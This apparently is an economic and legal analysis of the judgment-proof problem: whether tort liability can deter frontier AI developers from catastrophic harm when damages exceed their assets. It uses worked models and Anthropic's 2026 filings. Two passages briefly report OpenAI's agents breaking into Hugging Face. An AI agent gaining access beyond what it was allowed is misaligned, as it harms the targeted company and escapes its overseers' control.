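# Judgment-proof firms and the limits of after-the-fact liability for catastrophic AI harm

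## How liability deters harm and what "judgment-proof" means

Accident law, usually called tort law in English, lets victims sue whoever harmed them for damages. The prospect of paying damages also gives firms a reason to be careful. A firm is judgment-proof when it is unable, or not obliged, to pay the full damages for a harm it has caused. Liability gives such a firm less reason to be careful, because it pays nothing more for a worse accident once the damages exceed what it can or must pay.

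The problem is much older than AI, and economists developed most of the theory with drivers, nightclubs and nuclear plants in mind. It matters for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because the accidents that worry people most are very large, such as a model helping someone start an epidemic or an AI-run cyberattack shutting down a power grid. To see whether the threat of a lawsuit can still make a developer careful about such events, we first need to see how it works in ordinary cases.

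### How damages make a firm careful

A firm pays for its precautions, but much of the benefit goes to strangers. Compensatory damages correct this by making the firm pay victims an amount equal to their loss. A firm that expects to pay these damages whenever it causes harm will weigh that harm as if it were its own.

In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002), the Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell gives an example in which an accident would cost a stranger 100 and a firm can choose among three levels of care. Care is what the firm spends or gives up to make harm less likely or less severe.

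| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected loss to victim | Total cost to society | Firm's own cost, strict liability | Firm's own cost, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 13 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 14 | 6 |

Moderate care is best for society because it costs 3 and reduces expected losses by 5, while high care costs another 3 and reduces them by only 2 more. Strict liability makes a firm pay for the harm it causes, no matter how careful it was. The firm's own cost then equals the cost to society, so it chooses moderate care out of self-interest. Negligence, or fault-based liability, makes a firm pay only for harm caused by failing to take the care the law requires. If the court sets the required level at moderate, complying is the firm's cheapest option because it spends 3 and owes nothing.

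In a 1947 American case, Judge Learned Hand expressed the negligence standard as a formula: a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution whose burden, B, was smaller than the probability of the loss, P, times the size of the loss, L. When L is catastrophic, the formula can require very heavy precautions even if P is tiny. It does not determine how much a firm that skipped them would actually pay.

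A court applying strict liability has to establish the loss and who caused it. Under negligence, it must also determine how careful the firm was and how careful it should have been, and the standard tends to leave out whatever the court cannot observe. Shavell's example is how often a driver glances at the rear-view mirror. A similar example at an AI company might be how seriously staff took an odd result in a safety test. A strictly liable firm has reason to attend to such things even if a court cannot observe them.

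Strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity a firm does, not just how carefully it does it. In an extension of Shavell's example, doing the activity a third time is worth 9 to the injurer, costs 3 in care, and imposes an expected loss of 10 on others. A strictly liable injurer counts both costs and stops at two. A careful injurer under negligence counts only the 3 and does it a third time. For a frontier developer, testing and securing a model would be care, and deciding to train or release it would be activity. The difference between the two rules matters most for activities that stay dangerous even with every reasonable precaution, such as blasting.

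Deterrence through liability assumes that the injurer can pay, and company law makes that less certain. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested in a company but need not pay its debts, so a judgment against the company can normally be collected only from its own assets and insurance. The company may also have few assets from the start. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, noted that modern US state statutes typically required no minimum capital to incorporate.

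### From the disappearing defendant to the judgment-proof firm

The formal theory dates from 1983, when J. S. Summers published *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, a comment in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*. Shavell wrote the first version of his own paper that year, before Summers's came out. Summers assumed that injurers care only about average outcomes and that nobody sells liability insurance. Shavell allowed for insurance and for people who dislike risk, and he analyzed how much care injurers take separately from how much they engage in an activity.

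Some lawyers reserved "judgment-proof" for defendants with no assets, but Shavell applied it to anyone who cannot pay in full what he owes. In his example, a person with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000. Large firms can be judgment-proof too, because what matters is the harm relative to the assets. Shavell observed that a drug with bad side effects could exhaust the assets of even a large enterprise.

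This leads to two errors, which he illustrates with an electric utility. A utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it cannot be made to pay more than it has. It may then spend too little on safety. It takes a formal model to show how much care the utility gives up and why a negligence rule reduces the effect.

Shavell then discussed possible remedies, which supply much of the vocabulary for the debate about AI. A financial responsibility requirement obliges a firm to hold assets, a bond or insurance of a set amount before carrying on an activity. Insurance brings moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. For example, a utility with a $1 billion policy might skip some inspections if its insurer could not tell. Ex ante regulation means rules that authorities enforce before any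 harm occurs, such as licences, tests and audits. It works however poor the firm is, but only as well as the regulator understands the danger. Shavell also mentioned publicly financed funds for victims, which are similar to what people now call a government backstop, a state promise to pay losses above what firms and insurers cover.

### Cannot pay, cannot be sued, need not pay

For about twenty years, writers used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment-proof" as synonyms. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, a 2005 working paper by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, separated the two terms, and the distinction is worth keeping because the remedies differ.

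Take a firm with $100 million that might cause either a $10 million accident or a $1 billion one.

- If the only trouble is that it **cannot pay**, it bears the whole of the small accident and a tenth of the large one. Its incentives are sound until the harm passes its assets, and then they go flat.
- If victims **cannot find or sue it**, the shortfall is a percentage. They may never learn what caused their injury, or their claims may be too small to justify a lawyer, or the time limit for suing may have run out. Should half of all claims fail in this way, the firm expects to bear $5 million of the $10 million accident, and it would bear only half of the large one even if it had unlimited money.
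- If **a statute caps its liability**, the money may be sitting in the bank, but the law does not call for it. Under the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, in the version Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan cite, the cap for an onshore facility was $350 million. Statutory shields for AI developers would belong here as well.

Punitive damages, money that a court awards beyond the victim's loss to punish or deter, are the standard remedy when some defendants escape suit. If half the claims fail, doubling the award in the other half restores the expected payment. But doubling a $1 billion award against a firm with $100 million in assets achieves nothing. Economists have still proposed punitive damages for judgment-proof firms, and the version for AI would impose them for smaller accidents, where the firm can still pay.

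Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan group statutory caps with insolvency because both set a maximum on what a firm pays, whereas the chance of escaping suit reduces its expected payment by a proportion. The definition of judgment-proof therefore covers firms that are not obliged to pay full damages as well as firms that are unable to. Spending on safety lowers the limit set by insolvency, because it reduces the assets a victim could seize, but it does not change a statutory cap.

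### The law that would govern an AI accident today

In the United States, an AI accident would fall mainly under negligence and products liability. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that these already supply the basic tools, since manufacturers are liable for defects, users are liable for negligent use, and courts and juries decide what was reasonable. Products liability is strict in that the victim need not prove carelessness, but in most states the victim must prove a defect. According to *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), one common way to do this is to show that a reasonable alternative design could have avoided or limited a foreseeable risk.

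That is hard to show for a system whose makers cannot fully explain its outputs. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) includes the objection that it may be impossible to identify a design defect in an AI, whether courts treat it as a product or as an "abnormally dangerous activity", a tort category that carries strict liability. The objection seems strong for products but weaker for dangerous activities, where liability does not ordinarily require a defect. Courts would still have to decide that AI belongs in that category, and they have not settled whether it is a product, a service or something else.

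The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) imposes no-fault liability for defective software, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, but a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new one, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. As of June 2026, only Hungary had passed its law, and ten other states had published drafts.

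The directive does much to address two of the three failures. It makes suing easier because courts can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026). *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), from the law firm Eversheds Sutherland, explains that the directive also ends the old financial caps on liability and the €500 threshold for property claims. But even without caps, victims can collect only what the manufacturer and its insurers can pay.

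It also covers less than the phrase "no-fault liability for AI" suggests. Only natural persons can claim, and they cannot claim for property used exclusively for professional purposes or for pure economic loss alone. A hospital or bank that lost its systems to an AI-run cyberattack would have to rely on other law, mostly the national law of each member state. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to fill such gaps. It formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

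The directive also leaves a gap for harm during testing, because it covers products on the market or in service, and a model under test is not obviously either. Incidents with AI agents have made it more pressing to decide who is responsible for a system before its commercial release, a theme of *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). In October 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that summer, the European Parliament argued over reviving the withdrawn rules. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for a new liability act, which the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wants to cover testing and development. The centre-right Arba Kokalari answered that the AI Act, the EU's main set of ex ante rules, is already a full rulebook.

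The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, lists it as unclear whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI. Victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, partly because companies do not publish everything about how they manage risk. Responsibility is also spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users, and agents that work with little human oversight add to the uncertainty. These problems mostly make it hard to sue the right party, so for everyday AI harms, liability may fail more often because the responsible party escapes suit than because it cannot pay. In a catastrophe, ability to pay becomes the larger worry.

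### Harm beyond the firm's assets, and harm beyond the courts

Even if the law settled all these doubts in the victims' favour, so that a court could identify the developer, hold it liable and apply no cap, the judgment-proof problem would remain in two forms.

In the familiar case, a firm is judgment-proof because the harm it causes exceeds its assets. If a developer worth $50 billion causes $500 billion of damage, nine-tenths of the loss stays with the victims. But a court can still award damages and there are still people to receive the money, so an insurer, an industry pool or the state could in principle pay some of the rest, though each has limits. Harm is uninsurable when it is so large, or so destructive of institutions, that nobody could collect a judgment for it from the firm or its insurers.

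The judgment-proof problem is harder to solve when the harm would end the legal system itself, through human extinction or a collapse that leaves no working courts. A developer with ten times the assets would face no greater threat of damages, because no one could bring a claim.

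## Why a firm that cannot pay takes too little care

Shavell's 1986 model shows how much less care a firm takes when it cannot pay in full, even if courts always find it and hold it liable. The model assumes an accident of fixed size that hurts strangers who cannot protect themselves. The firm can make the accident less likely but not smaller, and in the first version of the model it has no insurance.

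### Shavell's model

Call the harm H, the cost of care x, and the chance of an accident p(x), since it depends on how much care the firm takes. More care always lowers the chance, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before. Society bears the cost of care and the expected harm:

*cost to society = x + p(x) × H*

Shavell calls care efficient when it minimises this sum. At that level of care, the last dollar spent reduces expected harm by one dollar.

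A strictly liable firm pays H if it can, and otherwise hands over its assets, A. If it looks only at its average costs, which economists call being risk neutral, it minimises

*cost to the firm = x + p(x) × (H or A, whichever is smaller)*

When A is at least as large as H, the two sums are equal and the firm chooses efficient care. When A is smaller, the firm stops spending on care too early, because it counts only the reduction in its own payments. At the point where it stops, another dollar of care saves the firm one dollar in expected payments but prevents H/A dollars of expected harm. A firm with $100 billion in assets that might cause $1,000 billion of harm will pass up precautions that would prevent up to ten dollars of expected harm for each dollar spent. Shavell also shows that care rises with assets, and that a firm with few enough assets may take no care at all.

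### An example with three levels of care

A hypothetical AI developer can take no care, partial care or full care with a model that might cause $1,000 billion of harm. The last three columns give the developer's expected cost under strict liability at three levels of assets. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Care | Cost of care | Chance of harm | Cost to society | Firm with 100 | Firm with 300 | Firm with 450 |
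|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1% | 10 | 1 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Partial | 1 | 0.5% | 6 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.25 |
| Full | 3 | 0.1% | 4 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.45 |

Full care is best for society, but none of these three firms chooses it, because the firm with $100 billion does best with no care and the other two do best with partial care.

The firm takes no care if its assets are below $200 billion, partial care from $200 billion to $500 billion, and full care above that. Going from no care to partial care costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of losing everything by 0.5 percentage points, a reduction worth $1 billion to a firm with $200 billion in assets. Going from partial to full care costs another $2 billion and cuts the chance by a further 0.4 percentage points, which is worth $2 billion to a firm with $500 billion in assets.

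The firm does not need the full $1,000 billion to behave well here, but only because the example has just three options. If it could vary its care smoothly, as in Shavell's model, any shortfall would reduce its care at least a little.

### Why negligence works better, and when it does not

Now suppose the court applies negligence and requires full care. A firm that complies spends $3 billion and owes nothing, even if the accident happens. Partial care costs it $1 billion plus half a percent of its assets, which is more than $3 billion once its assets pass $400 billion. The firm therefore takes full care above that level, instead of only above $500 billion.

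Shavell proves that the critical level of assets, above which a firm takes efficient care under negligence, is always below the harm. Firms with assets between that level and the harm therefore take more care under negligence than under strict liability. A firm with assets exactly equal to the harm takes efficient care under strict liability and still faces expected damages. Under negligence, the same care frees it from damages, so it strictly prefers to comply. A slightly poorer firm must then prefer to comply too.

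The advantage depends on whether a court limits damages to harm that proper care would have prevented. *The Robustness Case for Proportional Liability* (Stremitzer and Tabbach, 2014) discusses legal scholar Marcel Kahan's example of a cricket ground that needs a ten-foot fence but has a nine-foot one. The owner should pay for a ball that crosses between nine and ten feet, but not for one that crosses at twelve, because a ten-foot fence would not have stopped it.

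Applied strictly, this limit removes the advantage. In the AI example, the chance of an accident is 0.5% with partial care and 0.1% with full care. If a court could tell which accidents full care would have prevented, a firm taking partial care would expect to lose only 0.4% of its assets. Avoiding that loss is worth another $2 billion of care once the firm's assets reach $500 billion, the same threshold as under strict liability.

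After a catastrophe involving AI, a court would rarely know whether another round of testing would have prevented it. Stremitzer and Tabbach report that courts facing such doubt often award full damages if they cannot rule out that carelessness was the cause, which keeps the threshold at $400 billion. But a court might require proof that carelessness was more likely than not the cause. A developer that skipped an evaluation that would have caught one dangerous model in five would then owe nothing, because the harm would have happened anyway four times in five. The developer would therefore have no financial reason to run the evaluation.

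They favour a third approach, proportional liability, in which the firm pays the harm multiplied by the probability that its carelessness caused it. In the example, a firm that took partial care would owe 80% of the harm, or $800 billion. A firm with $400 billion cannot pay that, so it stands to lose everything, as under full damages, and the threshold stays at $400 billion. More generally, they show that proportional liability does at least as well as full damages, even when courts set the required level of care too high or too low.

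Setting the standard of care too high can make poorly funded developers less careful, and courts may well do so after a disaster, when hindsight makes almost any precaution look obvious. Suppose a fourth level of care costs $8 billion and leaves a 0.02% chance of harm. Its total cost to society, including expected harm, is $8.2 billion, against $4 billion for full care, so it is not worth having. If a court demands it anyway under negligence with full damages, no firm will comply, since even a firm that could pay for all the harm would do better to take full care and risk the damages. Every firm then behaves as it would under strict liability, and firms with between $400 billion and $500 billion take only partial care, although they would have taken full care if the court had required only that.

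### Too much risky activity

The model also explains why Shavell's electric utility might build a nuclear plant that it should not build. A firm goes ahead with an activity whenever its benefit exceeds its own expected cost, although it should weigh that benefit against the cost to society.

In the example, a developer with $100 billion in assets expects to pay $1 billion if it releases its model, so it would release a model worth $2 billion to it. Because it also takes no care, the release causes $10 billion in expected harm, and society's net loss is $8 billion on average. A strictly liable firm with enough assets to pay for the full harm would release the model only if it were worth more than $4 billion.

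Negligence is the weaker rule here because it lets even a careful firm engage in too much risky activity. A developer that takes full care will release a model worth $3.5 billion even though the release costs society $4 billion. A shortage of assets makes this excess activity worse.

### No reward for a smaller disaster

The size of the harm no longer affects the firm's choice of care. The thresholds of $200 billion and $500 billion under strict liability depend only on the cost of care, the chance of an accident and the firm's assets, so they would be the same if the harm were $10,000 billion instead of $1,000 billion. With the larger harm, the $8 billion level of care would be better for society because it would cut the total cost from $13 billion to $10 billion. But a strictly liable firm would choose it only if it had at least $6,250 billion to lose.

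Limited assets weaken a firm's incentives most for precautions that make an accident smaller rather than less likely. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest, 2004) adds these precautions, which Shavell left out. In its illustration, a firm has assets of 100 and a 10% chance of an accident. If taking less care raises the harm from 120 to 240, expected losses double from 12 to 24, but the firm's expected payment stays at 10 because it can pay at most 100. If taking less care instead doubles the chance of an accident, its expected payment doubles from 10 to 20. So a firm that cannot pay for the full harm still has some reason to prevent accidents but none to make them smaller.

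An AI developer can take care to limit the harm from an accident by planning how to shut a model down quickly, releasing it in stages so that early failures stay small, or agreeing to warn hospitals and power companies. Suppose one such measure costs $1 billion and would cut the harm from $1,000 billion to $300 billion, with a 0.5% chance of an accident either way. It would reduce expected harm by $3.5 billion, so it is worth taking.

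A strictly liable firm with $400 billion in assets will still reject the plan. With the plan, the firm could pay for all the harm from the smaller disaster, and its expected cost would be $2.5 billion. Without the plan, an accident would bankrupt it, but its expected cost is only $2 billion. The firm would need $500 billion in assets before it bought the plan. A firm with less than that would not choose a smaller amount of care instead, because Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest show that when care reduces only the severity of harm, a firm takes either the efficient amount or none.

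The firm may then spend too much elsewhere. Because it rejected the plan, it stands to lose $400 billion in an accident instead of $300 billion. Suppose an extra test costs $350 million and cuts the chance of an accident from 0.5% to 0.4%. The firm will buy the test, which cuts its expected loss by $400 million. If it had bought the plan, the test would have cut that loss by only $300 million and would not have been worth the money. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest call this the substitution effect. A developer could point to unusually heavy spending on testing while having nothing in place if a test fails.

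Negligence can correct this if courts treat the plan as part of reasonable care. A firm that adopts the plan then pays $1 billion and owes nothing, which is worthwhile for any firm with more than $200 billion in assets. An earlier study, *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003), also concluded that negligence with fully compensatory damages is the best of the solutions it compared when firms can affect the size of the harm. For AI, however, a court would need some idea of what good containment looks like before it could require it.

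### Can a firm that cannot pay take too much care?

Several economists have disputed the conclusion that judgment-proof firms are careless. Shavell assumed that care takes effort rather than money, so it does not reduce the firm's assets. He called this assumption an analytical convenience. It fits a driver paying attention better than a company buying safety equipment. Shavell (2005) later noted that the injurers in a related model are individuals, and that many but not all of the conclusions should carry over to firms.

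In 1990 the economist Beard analysed what happens when a firm pays for care out of the same money that victims would claim, and Miceli and Segerson (2002) give a simple version in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*. If an accident bankrupts the firm, a dollar it spent on care would have gone to victims anyway. The firm therefore bears the cost of that dollar only if no accident happens, so its expected cost is 1 − p(x) dollars, where p(x) is the probability of an accident. Victims in effect subsidise the firm's precautions, and a firm with assets close to the size of the harm may take more care than is efficient.

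The subsidy is only as large as the chance of the accident, so it can matter a great deal when accidents are common but is tiny for a rare catastrophe. In the AI example, a dollar spent on care costs the firm at least 99 cents. If care is paid for from seizable assets, the thresholds under strict liability move from $200 billion to $199 billion and from $500 billion to $500.5 billion. More generally, a formula in Stremitzer and Tabbach shows that a strictly liable firm that cannot pay takes excessive care only if the assets it has left after paying for care exceed a fraction 1 − p of the harm, where p is the chance of an accident at the efficient level of care. If that chance is 0.1%, the remaining assets must exceed 99.9% of the harm.

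Others have criticized the result on different grounds. van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, argue that a firm funded by shareholders would never keep spare money that victims could claim, but would pay it out as dividends. Each dollar of care then costs shareholders a full dollar in lost dividends, and the firm takes too little care, as Shavell said. They also find that the excess care depends on the firm fixing its care for a set period, and shrinks to zero as that period gets shorter. van 't Veld and Hutchinson (2009), in *Excessive spending by firms to avoid accidents*, conclude that the result requires quite specific assumptions and that, even when they hold, the excess is probably too small to matter.

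The dividend argument may be weaker for AI. A young developer that spends everything it raises on chips and staff pays no dividends, so its wealth stays exposed, as Beard assumed. But catastrophes are so rare that the subsidy is negligible for such a firm too. A negligence rule also removes most of the effect, because, as Miceli and Segerson show, a firm that can escape all liability by taking the required care has no reason to take more.

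Two further results change this picture only slightly. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that strict liability leads to more care than negligence when care costs money, the reverse of Shavell's ranking. According to Friehe (2007), in *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, MacMinn used the stricter version of negligence, in which the firm pays only for harm that its carelessness caused. In the AI example, if care is paid for from seizable assets, a firm takes full care under that version once it has $501 billion, against $500.5 billion under strict liability, so the reversal affects almost no firms. Friehe and Tabbach, in *Judgment Proofness and the Choice between Monetary and Nonmonetary Care*, let firms choose both kinds of care at once and find that spending on care may exceed the efficient level even under negligence. They also find that giving such firms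 more assets can raise the total cost to society. We therefore shouldn't assume that every extra dollar on a developer's balance sheet makes its models safer, though the subsidy in their model should also be small when accidents are rare.

Friehe's own objection concerns risk aversion, meaning that people dislike large losses more than their average cost would suggest. Someone whose assets exceed the harm may take less care as he gets richer, because the same loss hurts him less. That reason doesn't apply to someone whose assets fall slightly short of the harm, since an accident takes everything he has. In Friehe's numerical example the harm is 10, and people with assets between 9 and 10 take more care than people with 15.6 or more.

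Founders and managers with most of their wealth in one AI company may well be risk averse, and fear of ruin could make them more careful than the risk-neutral arithmetic implies. Shareholders with small stakes in many companies have less reason to be risk averse. However, Friehe's comparison involves people who can nearly pay, so it is no reassurance about a developer whose assets are a tenth of the harm. Fear of ruin also gives a firm no reason to limit a disaster it already cannot pay for, since it is ruined whether the damage is $200 billion or $2,000 billion.

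### Setting the standard by the firm's means

*Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability* (Ganuza and Gomez, 2004) shows that when a poor firm ignores a demanding standard of care, a court can get it to take more care by lowering the standard. Suppose a developer has $150 billion in assets. Meeting a standard of full care would cost it $3 billion, while taking no care would cost it $1.5 billion in expected losses, so it takes no care. If the court requires only partial care, the developer can avoid liability by spending $1 billion, so it complies, and the chance of a catastrophe is halved.

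In the model, the best standard for each firm is the lower of efficient care and the highest level of care the firm would still find worth meeting. In the model's worked example, a firm needs assets of about 37% of the harm before a court can get efficient care from it, and in the AI example it needs 40%. Both figures depend on invented costs of care, so neither is an estimate for real firms.

A single standard for a whole industry is harder to choose. Suppose one developer has $150 billion and another has $450 billion. If the standard is full care, the richer firm meets it and the poorer one does nothing, and the total cost to society is $14 billion. If the standard is partial care, both comply and the cost is $12 billion. With three rich developers for each poor one, full care is better, costing $22 billion compared with $24 billion for partial care. Ganuza and Gomez find that the best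 standard depends on how assets are spread across firms, not just on the average, so it can be lower for a richer group of firms than for a poorer one.

Requiring less care from defendants with few assets is a poor fit for AI developers. Ganuza and Gomez concede that this approach does not work when firms can change their assets, because it rewards them for holding less. They have in mind people who walk, cycle and garden, who do not arrange their finances around the risk of an accident. A company, however, can put a dangerous project in a subsidiary with little money. The lower standard would give it another reason to do so, and would let the firms least able to pay compensation take the largest risks.

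### Thinly funded rivals

A firm that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause also has a commercial advantage over competitors that can. Under strict liability, a developer with $100 billion expects a release to cost it $1 billion, while one that could pay for the whole harm expects $4 billion. The poorer firm can charge less and still make the same profit, although the expected cost to society is $10 billion for its release and $4 billion for the richer firm's.

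van 't Veld and colleagues follow this through to the whole industry. In their model firms compete freely, investors can move their money at will, and larger firms have no cost advantage in production or in preventing accidents. Once the law imposes strict liability, only the smallest firms survive, and all of them are too poor to pay for a serious accident. There is some evidence of such a shift. A 1990 study by Ringleb and Wiggins found that small firms entered hazardous American industries at higher rates after liability to workers rose sharply. Ringleb and Wiggins thought that large companies were handing over their most dangerous work. Competition between firms of different sizes would explain the pattern even if no company did that.

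Frontier AI does not meet the conditions for the extreme result. Very small firms cannot afford to train the most capable models, and van 't Veld and colleagues find that even modest economies of scale change the outcome. The pressure between large developers remains. A company with $150 billion can compete with one worth ten times as much, and if it takes no care, its expected cost per release is $1.5 billion under either rule, compared with $4 billion under strict liability and $3 billion under negligence for the richer rival. The gap is wider if speed also wins customers, since care often means delay.

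In this model, a more valuable firm takes more care because it has more to lose, which suggests that dominant developers with large profits would be more careful. But van 't Veld and colleagues show that market power never fully solves the problem, because a firm valuable enough to take efficient care must be charging its customers more than the socially best price.

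## What AI developers could pay after a catastrophe

In Shavell's model, a firm's care depends on what it has to lose. For a real company, that can mean the amount victims can collect from its cash, its investments and whatever it can still borrow or raise. It can also mean the company's market value, the price of all its shares, which its owners can lose and which may be many times larger.

Google and Meta have published accounts for years, but the start-ups that build frontier models mostly kept theirs private. That changed when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, prepared to sell shares to the public and filed a Form S-1 registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on 17 November, two days before the shares began trading.

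### Anthropic's cash and its bills

On 30 June 2026 Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to a filing quoted by the AI newsletter thezvi. It still had most of the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding. In November it sold another $107.3 billion of shares, $26 billion privately and the rest to the public, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the founders sold more than 23 million of their own shares at $83 each, so about $2 billion of the proceeds went to them. Adding the other $105 billion to the June balance gives roughly $237 billion, before bankers' fees and whatever Anthropic has earned or spent since June.

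Anthropic has also promised to spend nearly four times that much. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the total at $900.9 billion, most of it for computing. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

Some of these commitments are firmer than others. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027 (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). Its contracts with the three big cloud companies are much harder to leave. Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, a total of $276.2 billion (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). It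 can end those contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them. The fixed share of the full $900.9 billion is uncertain. Reuters put the fixed share of an earlier $518 billion total at about 80%, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

If Anthropic went bankrupt, the cloud companies could claim for their broken contracts alongside the victims of an accident. Suppose a court orders Anthropic to pay victims $500 billion and it has only $237 billion. With no other creditors, victims would get 47 cents on the dollar. If the cloud companies claimed their full $276 billion and ranked equally with the victims, victims would get 31 cents. The cloud companies would probably claim less, because they could rent the capacity to someone else. Any lender with security over Anthropic's assets would collect first.

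The bills also make caution more expensive. If Anthropic held back a model for further testing, it would lose revenue but still owe the cloud companies the same amount. Most of its revenue comes from business customers who pay by use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the company telling investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems are safe. He may well mean it, but keeping that promise now costs more than it would have before Anthropic signed those contracts.

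### What the owners could lose

At the offering price, Anthropic's shares were worth $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting stock options and similar claims. Subtracting $237 billion in cash from the lower figure leaves more than $860 billion, mostly the value investors placed on future profits.

A judgment large enough to bankrupt the company would cost its shareholders those future profits as well as the money in the bank. So for deterrence, Anthropic's assets are closer to $1.1 trillion than to $237 billion. In the earlier example of a model that might cause $1 trillion of harm, a developer with $237 billion to lose takes only partial care under strict liability, and one with $1.1 trillion takes full care.

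Victims can reach some of this value too. A company worth $1.1 trillion can sell new shares to pay a judgment, and a bankruptcy court can give victims shares in the reorganised company. But a catastrophe would reduce the value of the shares just when the damages fell due. Customers might leave and regulators might order models offline, while the cloud bills would continue. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

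Suppose Anthropic owes $500 billion after an accident. If the accident halves the value of the business apart from its cash, the company is still worth about $670 billion and could pay everyone by selling shares. If the accident destroys 80% of that value, the company is worth about $410 billion, and victims get at most 82% of what they are owed.

An accident has already delayed one developer's access to money, though on a small scale. OpenAI had planned to list its shares in 2026, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the listing, probably to 2027, after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to WGCU. Share prices can also move widely without an accident. SpaceX's shares listed in June at $135, rose above $200, fell to about $108 and were back near $135 in November.

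The fall in value reduces compensation more than deterrence. In the 80% case, the owners lose the full $1.1 trillion, but victims receive only $410 billion. The other $690 billion disappears because customers and investors lose confidence, which happens only if they learn of the accident and blame the company. If nobody can trace the harm to a developer, its owners may lose very little.

### Could a developer pay $20 billion?

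In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked which frontier developers could pay an unexpected judgment of about $20 billion. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and argues for compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes. He chose $20 billion because he thinks it is about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company, not as an estimate of how much harm AI might do.

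He concluded from mid-2025 figures that Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay. Each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars and a market value in the trillions.

He thought smaller start-ups would probably go bankrupt. Investors valued Imbue at about $1 billion, Mistral at about $6 billion and Scale AI at about $13 billion. Much of what such companies own is software and know-how, which is hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and their staff can leave. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

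Trout found the large start-ups harder to judge. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion but had lost an estimated $5 billion in 2024, and he thought it probably did not have $20 billion in cash. Its ability to pay would depend on whether investors put in more money or rushed to sell. He thought Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, was the start-up most likely to be able to raise the money. He considered Musk's xAI better able to pay than its low revenue suggested, partly because it controlled a large supercomputer and partly because Musk was the richest person in the world. Musk's wealth is a weak reason, because limited liability means he would not have to pay xAI's victims himself, though he might choose to.

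The fundraising of 2026 has shown that some of these developers could pay Trout's $20 billion. In June, Anthropic's cash and investments were more than six times that amount, even before its listing. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which raised $75 billion in its own listing. OpenAI could probably pay too, since $20 billion was only a fifteenth of its valuation in early 2025, but it has not published accounts like Anthropic's, so outsiders can't check its cash or debts.

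A developer's wealth may not help victims when the responsible party is a small company that uses the developer's model. For example, a software firm might connect a powerful model to a hospital's systems and cause an accident that it could never pay for. Victims may be able to collect from the developer, but only if a court finds that the developer was also at fault.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make defendants who cannot pay more common. A large company such as Meta can publish one, but so can a small laboratory or a university group with almost no assets. The person who removes a model's safeguards or uses it in an attack may have no money. The publisher might be able to pay, but it would argue that it did not control how others used the model.

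### Is lack of money the main reason for too little care?

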